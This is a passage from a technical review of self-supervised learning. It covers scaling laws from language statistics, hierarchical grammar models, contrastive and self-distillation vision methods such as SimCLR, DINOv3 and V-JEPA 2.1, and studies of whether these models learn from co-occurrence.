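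Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model with about 165 million parameters on real text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and generated about a million tokens at each of several points in training. Up to about 70 million training tokens, the output was statistically no different from unrelated words. At a billion, neighbouring words fitted together but whole sentences did not make sense, as in "I sort came to smile around, because I was in China okay." At 10 billion, words were correlated over longer distances and longer stretches made sense.

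Their image model, with about 120 million parameters, learned from ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The researchers compared 10,000 generated images from each stage with real ones, using the layers of ResNet-18, a separate trained network whose early layers represent local detail and whose later layers represent more abstract properties. The generated images came to resemble real ones at the early layers first, then at progressively later ones. This comparison measures resemblance to real images and doesn't test whether the diffusion model groups pictures of the same kind of object.

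Models should learn short-range patterns first from any data in which correlations weaken with distance, even if the data has no tree structure. Cagnetta and Wyart found that correlations between letters in Shakespeare's plays fall roughly as the distance to the power −1.4. Since sampling noise falls as the inverse square root of the amount of data, doubling the usable context should take about seven times as much text (2^2.8). They trained small transformers with context windows of different lengths, and the amount of data beyond which each one stopped improving grew with window length as predicted. Results on Wikipedia articles matched the prediction similarly well.

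In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used real text instead of an artificial grammar. They measured how quickly correlations between tokens in a text collection fall with distance (β) and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text (γ). From these they predicted that a model's avoidable error would fall as P^(−γ/2β), where P is the number of training tokens. The prediction closely matched the measured error of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on short stories and Wikipedia articles, especially with long context windows. This is the strongest quantitative evidence from real text that more data makes longer-range patterns learnable, but it does not show what the models build from those patterns.

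### Predicting representations instead of tokens

A network that predicts tokens has to connect higher and higher symbols to a target that stays at the bottom of the tree. Korchinski and colleagues asked what happens if the target moves up too. Once the toy learner has found the head and tail, it can predict one from the other and ignore the marks. The path between clue and target is then the same length at every level, and each level needs only about v·m³ examples.

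The difference becomes large in deep hierarchies. The estimates below are for 32 classes, 32 symbols per level and eight rules per symbol, and they leave out constant factors.

| What the network predicts | Examples needed | With 3 levels | With 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class label | n_c·m^L | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
| A missing token | v·m^(L+1) | 131,072 | 8,388,608 |
| Its own representations | v·m³ | 16,384 | 16,384 |

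Korchinski and colleagues proved the last result, up to logarithmic factors, for an algorithm that clusters one level at a time, as in the toy grammar. They then tested data2vec, a self-supervised method in which a "student" network sees an example with some tokens hidden. The student learns to predict the representations that a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of the student, computes from the full example. With four levels, the data it needed grew as m to the power 2.8, close to the predicted 3. For transformers of the same size that predicted the hidden tokens instead, the data needed grew much faster, as m to the power 5.

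The explanation for data2vec depends on assumptions about how the teacher's representations change during training, and all these tests used the artificial grammar. Korchinski and colleagues suggest comparing data2vec with next-token prediction at different training set sizes to see whether the advantage holds in practical models.

### Does real data have this structure?

Researchers have often taken the slow decay of correlations in text as evidence of a hidden hierarchy. The argument comes from Henry Lin and Max Tegmark, who showed in 2017 that correlations in simple probabilistic grammars fall exponentially with the number of steps through the parse tree. If the tree is balanced, distance along the text also grows exponentially with the number of steps, so correlations decay as a power law of distance, as they do in real text.

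In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) checked the assumptions on about a million parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, then on Wikipedia and Japanese text. Neither assumption held, and the sentence trees also differed significantly from those of a simple probabilistic grammar. English sentences tend to grow down one side, as in "she said that he knew that it had rained", instead of dividing into equal halves. Sentences still have a hierarchy, but the decay of correlations is poor evidence for the balanced tree that the Random Hierarchy Model assumes. Paragraphs and chapters might fit a balanced tree better, but Nakaishi and colleagues could not test this because existing collections of annotated text are too small.

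The evidence is weaker for images. Cagnetta and colleagues (2023) estimated that learning CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in 10 classes, takes roughly 1,000 to 30,000 labelled pictures, which is comparable to what modern networks need. The estimate assumes three levels and between 5 and 15 rules per symbol. But they chose those values because they seemed reasonable, without measuring them in the pictures, and the range is wide enough to fit many outcomes. The model also always produces every part in a fixed place, whereas a real picture of a dog behind a fence may show only a tail and one ear.

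Natural language is also more ambiguous than the Random Hierarchy Model, in which each sequence has only one possible parent. The words "the complex houses", for example, could be a noun phrase or a subject followed by a verb. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) allowed rules to produce either two or three symbols, so a learner no longer knows where one group ends and the next begins. Two neighbouring symbols might form a pair, belong to the same triple, or belong to separate groups.

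One solution uses averages over many sentences. With a large vocabulary, true pairs correlate with the sentence's label much more strongly than accidental neighbours do. A learner can identify the pairs first, subtract their contribution from the correlations of triples, and then identify the triples. It keeps every grouping the rules allow and moves up a level, where the false groupings add little to the correlations.

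This requires more data. If m₂ is the number of two-symbol rules per symbol and both rule lengths are equally likely, each extra level multiplies the data needed by about 8m₂, but the total still grows only as a power of typical sentence length. Convolutional networks and transformers both followed the predicted scaling. When the researchers made the grammar so ambiguous that some sentences fitted several classes, the convolutional networks' error levelled off at the lowest value any classifier could reach. These networks were trained with labels, and every branch of the tree had the same number of levels, so the result doesn't yet show that unlabelled training resolves ambiguity in ordinary text.

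### Do layers correspond to levels?

The Random Hierarchy Model partly supports the idea that each layer of a network handles one level of the hierarchy, with edges in the early layers and objects in the late ones. In the convolutional classifiers that Cagnetta and colleagues trained in 2023, swapping synonyms at the lowest level no longer affected the representations from the second layer onwards, swapping them one level higher no longer affected those from the third onwards, and so on. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a convolutional network with L layers can learn the L-level task from roughly m^L labelled examples if training proceeds one layer at a time. However, their network groups the tokens exactly as the tree does, so the match between layers and levels is partly built in.

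Depth alone is also not enough. Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks in a regime where the internal features barely change, and these networks needed exponentially more data even when their architecture matched the tree.

Transformers don't have such a tree built in, and their layers correspond less neatly to levels. Korchinski and colleagues found that, after its third block of layers, the data2vec network had grouped synonyms from all three hidden levels. You therefore can't tell from a concept's place in the hierarchy which layer of a transformer to search for it.

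## How do current vision models learn from unlabelled images and video?

The tests of data2vec described above used an artificial grammar, but its developers built it for real data, and related methods now train on photographs and video. These methods fall into three main families. Contrastive methods train a network to pick out two views of the same picture. Self-distillation methods train it to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, and masked prediction methods train it to fill in missing parts.

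A training step is much the same in every family. The computer draws a batch of unlabelled examples, makes altered or partial versions of them, measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The families differ in what they treat as occurring together and in how they prevent collapse, which would minimise the error in any method that only rewarded matching. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, distinguish complete collapse, in which every input gets the same vector, from dimensional collapse, in which the vectors differ but fill only a small part of the available space.

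### Contrastive learning

The best-known early contrastive method for images is SimCLR, which Ting Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020. It takes two random crops of each photograph in a batch and changes their colours at random. Without the colour changes, a network could match crops mostly by their shared colours, as Isola and colleagues' patch network did. The backbone turns each crop into a vector, and a small network called the projection head turns that into a second vector, z, which is used to compute the loss.

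For each crop, z⁺ is the vector of its partner in the positive pair, and the crops of all other photographs in the batch are negatives. The InfoNCE loss is

L = −log [ e^(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ e^(s(z, z′)/τ) ]

Here s is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the partner and all the negatives, and τ is a fixed number called the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct partner.

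Suppose a crop of a dog has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner, 0.6 to a crop of a different dog and 0.3 to a crop of a boat. With τ = 0.1, the partner gets a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its probability, so it pushes the other dog away 20 times as hard as the boat. This works against forming the category "dog". In HaoChen's account, dogs can still end up together because chains of similar crops connect them.

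InfoNCE is closely related to the counting methods. With enough negatives and a flexible enough network, the best value of s/τ is the PMI of the two crops plus a term that does not depend on the second crop. SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder also use contrastive learning, but they learn from the co-occurrence of images and captions.

### Self-distillation

DINO, which Mathilde Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses no negatives. Like data2vec, it trains a student network to match a slowly updated teacher. The current version, DINOv3, takes two large crops 256 pixels wide and eight small ones 112 pixels wide from each photograph. The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives all ten. The student may receive 49 patches showing a dog's hind leg and have to match what the teacher computes from 256 patches showing the whole dog on a beach. DINO therefore learns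 from the co-occurrence of a part and its wider scene.

Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure step by step in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*. The projection heads of the teacher and student networks give each crop a score for each of K outputs, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. DINOv3 has about 256,000 of these outputs for whole crops. Nobody names them, and they work like provisional categories whose contents are determined during training. If the teacher's probabilities are q and the student's are p, the loss is the cross-entropy −Σ q log p. With three outputs, a teacher at (0.9, 0.1, 0) and a student at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the loss is 0.58. It would fall to 0.33 if the student matched the teacher exactly.

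Only the student learns from this error. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's:

teacher ← μ · teacher + (1 − μ) · student

With μ = 0.99, for example, the teacher is roughly an average of the student's last 100 versions. A stop-gradient blocks the error signal from reaching the teacher.

The loss would be zero if both networks put every picture in output 1, so DINO needs other protection against this collapse. The original version centres the teacher's scores by subtracting their running average, which stops one output from dominating. Centring alone could make all outputs equally likely for every picture, which would be just as uninformative, so DINO also sharpens the teacher's probabilities with a low temperature. DINOv3 replaces centring with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the teacher's probabilities so that the outputs receive similar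 totals across the batch. This favours groups of similar size, although dogs and fire hydrants are not equally common in photographs. DINOv3 also adds a small loss that spreads the vectors in a batch apart.

DINOv3 combines self-distillation with a form of masked prediction called iBOT. iBOT hides some patches in the student's large crops and trains the student to predict the teacher's outputs at those positions. It uses the co-occurrence of a patch and its surroundings.

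Weng and colleagues trained DINO with and without iBOT on ImageNet, at four model sizes. Adding iBOT improved classification, segmentation and object detection at every size. But in the two smaller models, it made patches harder to match between views. For example, a tracker using a smaller model's features became more likely to swap two similar dogs when they overlapped in a video. In the two larger models, matching generally stayed as accurate or improved, but colour and texture became harder to read from the last layer. Learning what a patch shows can therefore remove some of the detail needed to tell one dog from another.

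### Why researchers discard the projection head

After training, researchers usually remove the projection head and use the backbone's vectors. Chen and colleagues found that a linear probe on SimCLR scored more than 10 percentage points higher with the vector before the head than with the vector after it.

Their explanation was that the loss trains the head to remove whatever differs between two views. If training changes colours at random, the head's output should not depend on colour. That helps with matching crops but makes it harder to tell a ripe tomato from a green one. With a head in between, the backbone can keep the colour while the head removes it. In line with this, Chen and colleagues could tell from the backbone's vector whether a picture had been rotated, but could barely do so from the head's output.

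Masked prediction methods also have parts that researchers usually discard, such as the decoder that draws missing pixels or the predictor that estimates missing representations. But *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), for example, kept the predictor in tests of forecasting what people will do next in a video, because it could estimate the representation of a future frame.

### Predicting pixels or representations

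A masked autoencoder, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2021, hides about three quarters of a picture's patches and passes the rest to the backbone. A small decoder takes the resulting vectors, along with markers for the missing positions, and predicts the hidden pixels. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and true pixels. The model therefore learns from the co-occurrence of pixels in neighbouring regions. If the backbone collapsed completely and produced the same vector for every picture, the decoder could not reconstruct the pictures and the loss would be high.

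Training a network to predict hidden pixels has a drawback, because much of an image's detail is unpredictable. From the visible half of a dog, the network can reasonably infer that there are hind legs, but not where each hair lies. A squared-error loss still counts every pixel, so the network spends capacity on textures such as fur and sand.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts representations instead. V-JEPA 2.1 is a family of such models from Meta, trained on images and video. In the main phase of training, a video clip has 16 frames of 256 × 256 pixels. The network cuts it into blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 high and two frames long, which gives 2,048 blocks. As in data2vec, the student receives the clip with many blocks missing and the teacher receives all of it. A predictor combines the student's vectors with markers for the missing positions and tries to reproduce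 the teacher's vectors there. The original V-JEPA loss is

L = (1/|M|) · Σ ‖ predicted vector − teacher's vector ‖₁

|M| is the number of hidden blocks in the set M, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences between two vectors. The teacher's vectors can leave out details such as the position of every hair, so the student does not have to predict them. This target does not rule out collapse, so the method relies on the stop-gradient and the slow teacher to prevent it. Because the blocks extend through time, co-occurrence can include events a moment apart, such as a hand reaching for a cup and the cup then being lifted.

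### How DINOv3 keeps its patches apart

Longer training kept improving DINOv3's classification of whole images, but its segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. Siméoni and colleagues traced this to the vectors that represent small patches of an image. Early in training, the vector for a patch on one object resembled those for other patches on that object. Later it also resembled the vectors for unrelated patches elsewhere, and patch vectors in general moved closer to the vector for the whole image, so they held less information about where things were.

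Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier checkpoint whose patches were still distinct. A Gram matrix lists the dot products between all pairs of patch vectors in an image. If X_S holds the student's patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and X_G holds those of the earlier checkpoint, the added loss is

L_Gram = ‖ X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ ‖²

or the sum of squared differences between the two matrices. Suppose the similarity between a dog's ear and the sand was 0.1 in the checkpoint but has drifted to 0.5 in the student. This pair appears twice in the matrix, so it adds 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 to the loss. The vectors themselves can still change. Rotating them all together, for example, would leave every similarity the same.

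Siméoni and colleagues added this loss after a million training steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. A linear layer trained on the patch vectors scored 50.3 mIoU on the segmentation benchmark ADE20k without Gram anchoring and 53.6 with it. The score rose to 55.7 when the researchers gave the checkpoint images at twice the resolution and shrank its feature maps to match the student's. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.0%. A checkpoint taken at a million steps worked worse than one from 100,000 or 200,000, because its patch vectors had already degraded.

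The loss can only preserve relationships that the checkpoint already has. When Weng and colleagues anchored to a checkpoint trained without iBOT, patch matching improved substantially in a medium-sized model. In a larger model, the main improvement was that more colour and texture could be read from the deep layers.

### Why V-JEPA 2.1 also trains on visible patches

The previous version, V-JEPA 2, recognised actions well, but its patch vectors were noisy. Mur-Labadia and colleagues suspected that this was because the loss covered only hidden patches. It did not train the student to make a visible patch's vector describe that patch, so the vector could store information about the whole scene instead. They therefore applied the same prediction loss to visible patches as well.

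On ADE20k, a linear layer trained on the patch vectors improved from 22.2 to 33.8 mIoU. But accuracy fell from 82.2% to 72.6% on ImageNet and from 72.8% to 62.5% on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising actions in video. One possible reason is that a network can predict a visible patch partly by copying its vector, which requires no understanding of the scene. The researchers reduced the problem by giving visible patches less weight the farther they were from a hidden one. The weight is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the distance in blocks, so a patch four blocks away counts half as much as a patch one block away. The figures above include this weighting.

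Applying the losses to three intermediate layers as well as the last one recovered most of the lost accuracy. The model reached 80.8% on ImageNet and 72.1% on actions, and its segmentation score rose to 38.6. More varied images, a larger network and higher resolution accounted for most of the further rise in segmentation, to 47.9. As with DINOv3, good vectors for the whole scene did not guarantee good vectors for its parts, so the researchers had to train for both.

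### Can one constraint replace the devices against collapse?

Balestriero and LeCun compare the usual way of designing protections against collapse to "a game of Whac-A-Mole". Their method, LeJEPA, has no negatives, teacher or stop-gradient. One term of its loss makes the vectors of different views of a picture similar. A second term pushes the vectors in a batch towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a round cloud with the same bell-curve spread in every direction.

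The second term, called SIGReg, projects the vectors onto many random lines and compares the values on each line with a standard bell curve, because checking a cloud with hundreds of dimensions directly would be hard. For a line with direction a, it calculates φ(t), the average of e^(i·t·a·z) over the vectors z in the batch. For a standard bell curve, φ(t) would be e^(−t²/2), and SIGReg adds up the squared differences between the two over a range of t. If every vector were zero, φ(1) would be 1 instead of 0.61, and the same mismatch would appear on every line.

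Balestriero and LeCun prove that, among distributions with the same total spread, this one minimises certain errors of later probes when nobody knows the task in advance. LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a large vision transformer and a linear probe. Its training loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with later accuracy, so researchers could use the loss to choose between training runs without labels.

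A perfect Gaussian cloud has no gaps between clusters, however, so the target itself does not separate dogs from boats. Any such grouping has to come from matching the views. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, also dispute the proof's relevance. They argue that the proof concerns the worst possible task, whereas natural tasks have structure that an uneven distribution can reflect.

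They also found that SIGReg can miss dimensional collapse. They took batches of 256 vectors with 64 dimensions and adjusted them to lower the SIGReg score while confining them to fewer dimensions. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed the test, as did 90% of those confined to 32. Using more lines did not help detect the collapse, but using larger batches did. The confined batches were designed to pass, but vectors from real LeJEPA training also used far fewer dimensions than a Gaussian cloud would.

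Part of this unevenness appears to be useful. When views of a picture disagree, perhaps because some crops miss the animal, shortening the picture's vectors lowers the matching loss. In trained networks, ambiguous pictures had shorter vectors, so vector length depended on direction, which an isotropic Gaussian rules out. Das and Chaudhari designed a replacement, PolarReg, that controls the distributions of length and direction but allows the two to be related. Vector length can then indicate, without labels, how clear a picture is. A linear probe on PolarReg's vectors correctly classified 76.7% of all ImageNet validation pictures, and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest vectors.

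They also list ImageNet linear probe results for all the main families. Every backbone in the table below was trained only on ImageNet images, without labels.

| Method | What it learns to match or predict | Backbone size | Passes through the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | Two views, against negatives | Base | 300 | 76.7% |
| DINO | A teacher's output for the image | Base | 400 | 78.2% |
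| iBOT | A teacher's outputs for image and patches | Base | 400 | 79.8% |
| Masked autoencoder | Hidden pixels | Large | 1,600 | 75.1% |
| I-JEPA | Hidden representations | Huge | 300 | 79.3% |
| LeJEPA | Other views, with a Gaussian constraint | Large | 100 | 75.6% |
| PolarReg | Other views, with separate length and direction constraints | Large | 400 | 78.8% |

The models differ in size and training time, so their exact ranking is unreliable. Still, iBOT scored highest with one of the smallest backbones, so the newer constraints have simplified training but have not yet improved on the older techniques in this test. The masked autoencoder scored low despite its long training, which fits the view that predicting pixels makes information about categories less accessible.

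### What frozen backbones can do

The most impressive DINOv3 results depend on large decoders trained with human labels. On COCO, a standard test of finding and naming objects, a system using DINOv3's frozen backbone reached 66.1 mAP, a score that rewards correct classes and tightly fitting boxes. Its decoder has 100 million parameters, and Siméoni and colleagues trained it first on Objects365, a large collection of labelled boxes, and then on COCO. The system combined predictions at several image sizes to reach that score, and scored 65.6 without doing so. Competing systems that retrained their backbones for the task reached up to 66.0.

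DINOv3 reached 63.0 mIoU on ADE20k, matching the best earlier system, using a decoder with 927 million parameters trained on three labelled datasets. With a single linear layer instead of that decoder, it scored 55.9, which is a better guide to what the backbone learned by itself.

The table below compares DINOv3 with the two caption-trained models and V-JEPA 2.1, using lighter additions on top of frozen backbones.

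| Test | Trained on top | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder | V-JEPA 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | Linear classifier (attention-based for V-JEPA 2.1) | 88.4% | 89.1% | 89.3% | 85.5% |
| ADE20k regions, mIoU | Linear layer | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.9 | 47.9 |
| NYUv2 depth, error (lower is better) | Linear layer | 0.309 | 0.494 | 0.590 | 0.307 |
| Something-Something v2 actions | Small attention-based classifier | 70.8% | 70.2% | 70.4% | 77.7% |

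The caption-trained models score slightly higher than DINOv3 on ImageNet, even though DINOv3 trained on ImageNet's own images as well as the automatically selected web images that made up most of its data. DINOv3 leads them by at least 13 points on ADE20k segmentation and estimates depth much more accurately. This may be because captions usually name what a picture contains without indicating which pixels belong to it.

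DINOv3 outperforms SigLIP 2 on ADE20k even when the models are similar in size. A 300-million-parameter version of DINOv3, trained to imitate the large one, scores 54.9, compared with 43.6 for a SigLIP 2 model of the same class. DINOv3 also beats two models that learned partly from networks trained on human-drawn masks, AM-RADIO (53.0) and a variant of the Perception Encoder (49.3). Attempts to outline objects without any labels start from these patch vectors.

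V-JEPA 2.1 is well ahead of DINOv3 on actions, for which the order of events matters. The exact margin is uncertain because the two teams tested video differently. The older V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3% in its developers' tests and 75.4% in those of Siméoni and colleagues. Even the lower score is well above DINOv3's 70.8%, so training on video probably teaches regularities that single photographs do not contain. Mur-Labadia and colleagues used the same procedure to test how well V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv3 predict which object a person will touch next, how and when. V-JEPA 2.1 scored 7.71 mAP and DINOv3 scored 5.68.

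## Is co-occurrence what these models learn from?

The usual explanation for methods such as SimCLR and DINO is invariance. When two crops of a photograph show the same object, such as a dog's head in one and its hind legs in the other, a network that matches them learns to ignore which part it sees, where the part is and how it is lit. Designers therefore try to choose alterations that would leave a human label unchanged. But the crops are random, so in a photograph of a laid table, one may show a fork and the other a slice of pie, with no object in common. If the network still matches them, it learns that forks and food are found together.

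Both explanations start from things that appear in the same photograph. They differ on whether pairs of different objects are errors that do little harm to learning or evidence that the network learns from. Aubret and colleagues tested this directly in their 2026 study of projection heads.

They first estimated how common such mixed pairs are. They drew a million pairs of crops from ImageNet's training images, using a standard setting that lets a crop cover as little as 8% of the photograph. A trained classifier then named the contents of each crop. Counting every pair with different names gives too high an estimate, since the classifier might assign two crops of one dog to different breeds, so the researchers counted only pairs in which neither crop's name was among the classifier's top five guesses for the other. They estimated that about 15% of pairs were mixed, such as a chair and a glass,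 or a hedgehog and grass. The figure is rough, because a classifier can guess badly when a crop shows nothing but grass.

### What the projection head encodes

A network might give forks and plates similar vectors just because the test photographs show both on tables. To rule this out, Aubret and colleagues cut the objects out of their backgrounds with a segmentation model and discarded the bad cut-outs by hand. One test used 736 cut-outs from THINGS, covering 53 kinds of object that also appear in COCO. The co-occurrence counts, meaning how often two kinds of object appear in the same photograph, came from COCO's human labels.

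For each layer, the researchers averaged the vectors of each kind of object and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of averages. They then used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking of these similarities with the ranking of the co-occurrence counts. Kendall's tau is the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Multiplied by 100, it is 100 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

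DINO's backbone scored 9.0, and the best layer of its projection head scored 33.4. Ignoring ties, the head's ranking agreed with the counts on about 67% of comparisons and the backbone's on about 55%. The table lists the backbone's score first and the best head layer's score second. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method, BYOL is a self-distillation method, and VICReg prevents collapse by keeping the entries of its vectors varied and uncorrelated.

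| Model | Match with COCO co-occurrence | Match with human similarity judgments | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 1.5 → 13.7 | 17.8 → 19.8 | 90.0% → 88.7% |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 3.5 → 22.3 | 18.3 → 22.7 | 89.9% → 83.1% |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 2.6 → 16.8 | 17.7 → 23.5 | 87.4% → 83.9% |
| MoCo v3, vision transformer | 6.5 → 14.8 | 18.1 → 22.9 | 89.7% → 89.6% |
| DINO, vision transformer | 9.0 → 33.4 | 30.5 → 31.1 | 92.9% → 92.3% |

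The last column shows how often a picture's vector was closer to another picture of the same category than to pictures of other categories. In every model, accuracy was highest in the backbone and fell further in the deeper layers of the head, dropping to 86.0% in the last layer of DINO's head.

This pattern fits Chen and colleagues' idea that the head removes whatever differs between two views. If some training pairs match a fork with food, the head would remove the difference between them and keep something like "dining". The backbone is further from the loss and can still represent the two separately. When Aubret and colleagues retrained BYOL with a single linear layer as its head, the match with COCO co-occurrence was 2.3, compared with 22.5 for the usual head.

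The comparison favours the head somewhat, because it sets the best of several head layers against one backbone layer. The gap is also smaller on LVIS, which labels many more kinds of object. There, DINO's score rises only from 39.8 to 43.3, and BYOL's falls from 39.8 to 39.3. The head's final layer also usually did poorly. This is odd if training pulls co-occurring objects together, because that layer is closest to the loss.

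Even if a model's features reflect co-occurrence, training it to match crops may also not be the cause. Things found together often look alike, as steel forks and knives do, and they still look alike with the background removed. A ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels scored 10.6 on the COCO test, higher than the backbones of all three self-supervised ResNet-50s in the table. The head's advantage over its own backbone is therefore better evidence that matching crops is the cause than the score of any single layer.

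The human judgments come from the odd-one-out test on THINGS. In every model, the best head layer matched them better than the backbone did, by margins from 0.6 for DINO to 5.8 for VICReg. DINO's backbone matched them better than any head layer of the other four models, so the method mattered more than the layer. Across 101 layers from 26 models, those that matched COCO co-occurrence better also tended to match the human judgments better, with a correlation of 0.52, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation between layers. The human judgments match the co-occurrence counts with a tau of only 26.6, so people evidently use much more than shared settings to judge similarity.

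Some contexts are part of others, as a kitchen is part of a home. Aubret and colleagues found no consistent order in which the head's layers capture them, such as narrow contexts in early layers and broad ones in later layers. They divided the LVIS categories into 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 contexts and checked which layer captured each division best. In a DINO model with a four-layer head, the third layer was best for 3 and 10 contexts, the fourth for 30 and 100, and the first for 300.

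### Does co-occurrence help networks learn categories?

Models whose heads matched COCO co-occurrence more closely also had higher ImageNet accuracy, with a correlation of 0.78, but this could be because better models do better on both measures. To test whether co-occurrence helps, Aubret and colleagues created it artificially.

The researchers assigned the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random to 300 contexts, so that terriers, canoes and teapots might share one. With probability p, the second image in a positive pair came from a photograph of a different class in the same context. They trained SimCLR and DINO for 100 passes through the data. Accuracy was highest at p = 0.3, up to 5.52 percentage points above training without the artificial contexts. It declined as p increased further, and DINO collapsed at 0.7 and 0.9. At p = 0.3, dividing the classes into more, smaller contexts worked better.

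The spectral calculation used earlier for forks and boats suggests why a moderate share works best. Suppose each context has three classes and no two photographs produce the same crop. Without mixed pairs, nothing links different photographs, and every pattern that separates them has an eigenvalue of 1. Mixed pairs change this:

| What the pattern separates | Eigenvalue | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.67 |
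|---|---|---|---|
| One context from another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two photographs of one class | 1 − p | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Two classes in one context | 1 − 1.5p | 0.55 | 0 |

At p = 0.3, contexts stand out, so training rewards the network for grouping terrier pictures with each other and with canoes and teapots. Training also still rewards telling the three classes apart, but that reward disappears at p = 2/3. The calculation leaves out the network's tendency to give similar pictures similar vectors, so it can't predict the best value of p exactly.

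The random contexts have an advantage as evidence because they pair classes that don't look alike, such as terriers and canoes, so the improvement has to come from the pairing itself. However, Aubret and colleagues needed the class labels to build the pairs. Knowing a picture's context narrows 1,000 possible classes to three or four, and the pairs reveal these contexts over the course of training. The network therefore receives a good deal of label information without seeing any class names.

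The artificial contexts are also much more consistent than real ones. A terrier always appears with members of the same few classes, whereas a real fork may appear with a plate, a birthday cake or a laptop. The experiment establishes that consistent co-occurrence can help a network learn categories, but not that the mixed pairs in ordinary photographs do so, or by how much.

### Matching parts with the whole

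In their earlier paper, *Seeing the Whole in the Parts*, Aubret and colleagues used natural co-occurrence without any labels. A convolutional network calculates a vector for each region of a picture and then averages these into one vector for the whole. Standard training compares only the whole-image vectors. Their method, CO-SSL, also matches each region of one view with the whole of the other. The version based on BYOL adds the loss

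L_local = −(2/n) · Σ [ cos(pᵢ, z) + cos(p, zᵢ) ]

where n is the number of regions, pᵢ and p are the student's vectors for region i and for the whole of one view, and zᵢ and z are the teacher's vectors for the other view. A trunk and a tusk both have to match the elephant picture as a whole, so their vectors also move towards each other.

In a standard ResNet-50, each region vector can draw on an area larger than the picture. The CO-SSL researchers therefore redesigned the network so that each vector could depend on a square of at most 99 × 99 pixels, about 20% of a 224 × 224 picture. After 100 passes through ImageNet, CO-SSL reached 71.5% accuracy on a linear probe, compared with 70.1% for BYOL. The gap was larger when they trained on only a tenth of the images, with CO-SSL at 53.4% and BYOL at 46.1%. Giving BYOL several extra small crops per picture raised its scores to 70.9% and 52.5%,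 closing most of the gap in both cases.

Further results link the improvement to co-occurrence within the picture. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, matching one region with the whole gave 84.2% accuracy, and matching 64 gave 87.7%. Regions between 67 and 163 pixels wide worked better than smaller or larger ones. These regions helped most when each crop covered at least 70% of the photograph. The two crops then showed nearly the same thing, so they provided little information about which parts go together. In that setting, matching regions with the whole could partly replace small crops.

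A plain average of the region vectors scored 71.2% on ImageNet, almost as much as the full network. The network could therefore recognise most categories from a collection of parts, without a separate step to work out their arrangement. The region vectors within a picture had also become more alike, which made the network less sensitive to missing regions. When the researchers randomly discarded between 50% and 90% of the regions, the redesigned network averaged 65.5% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for BYOL.

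These results support the idea that the models learn from co-occurrence, but they don't settle the dispute over mixed pairs. An elephant's trunk and tusk are parts of one object, so learning to ignore which of them is visible is also a form of invariance. The whole-image vector also includes the grass and any other animals, and the experiments don't separate their contribution from that of the elephant's parts.

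### Looking around in first-person video

Video also lets models learn from things that appear moments apart. In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) used Ego4D, about 3,600 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, or roughly five months of a person's visual experience. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so the researchers cropped each frame to a square, usually 224 pixels wide, around the point where the wearer was looking. Eye trackers had recorded this point for 45 hours of the video, and a gaze-prediction model estimated it for the rest.

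They then trained MoCo v3 for one pass over the resulting 64 million frames. Each positive pair was two crops from the same recording, taken up to three seconds apart for a ResNet-50 and up to one second apart for a vision transformer. This rewards representations that change slowly. A pair can show one object from two sides, as when the wearer turns a cup in their hands, or two objects from one scene, as when they glance from the cup to the kettle.

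Compared with training on whole frames without pairing across time, the method barely changed ImageNet accuracy, which rose from 49.50% to 49.58% for the ResNet-50 and from 49.47% to 49.86% for the transformer. It helped much more with recognising individual objects from new angles or against new backgrounds, raising the ResNet-50's average from 59.0% to 67.0%. Scene recognition got worse, falling from 44.5% to 39.8% for the transformer, probably because the crops remove much of the background.

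The researchers also varied the crops and the time pairing separately, and measured how closely each model's representations of objects matched co-occurrence counts from COCO. They scored the match with centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same arrangement.

| Training | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frames, no pairing across time | 0.315 | 0.453 |
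| Gaze crops, no pairing across time | 0.320 | 0.406 |
| Gaze crops, paired across time | 0.325 | 0.481 |
| Whole frames, paired across time | 0.335 | 0.487 |

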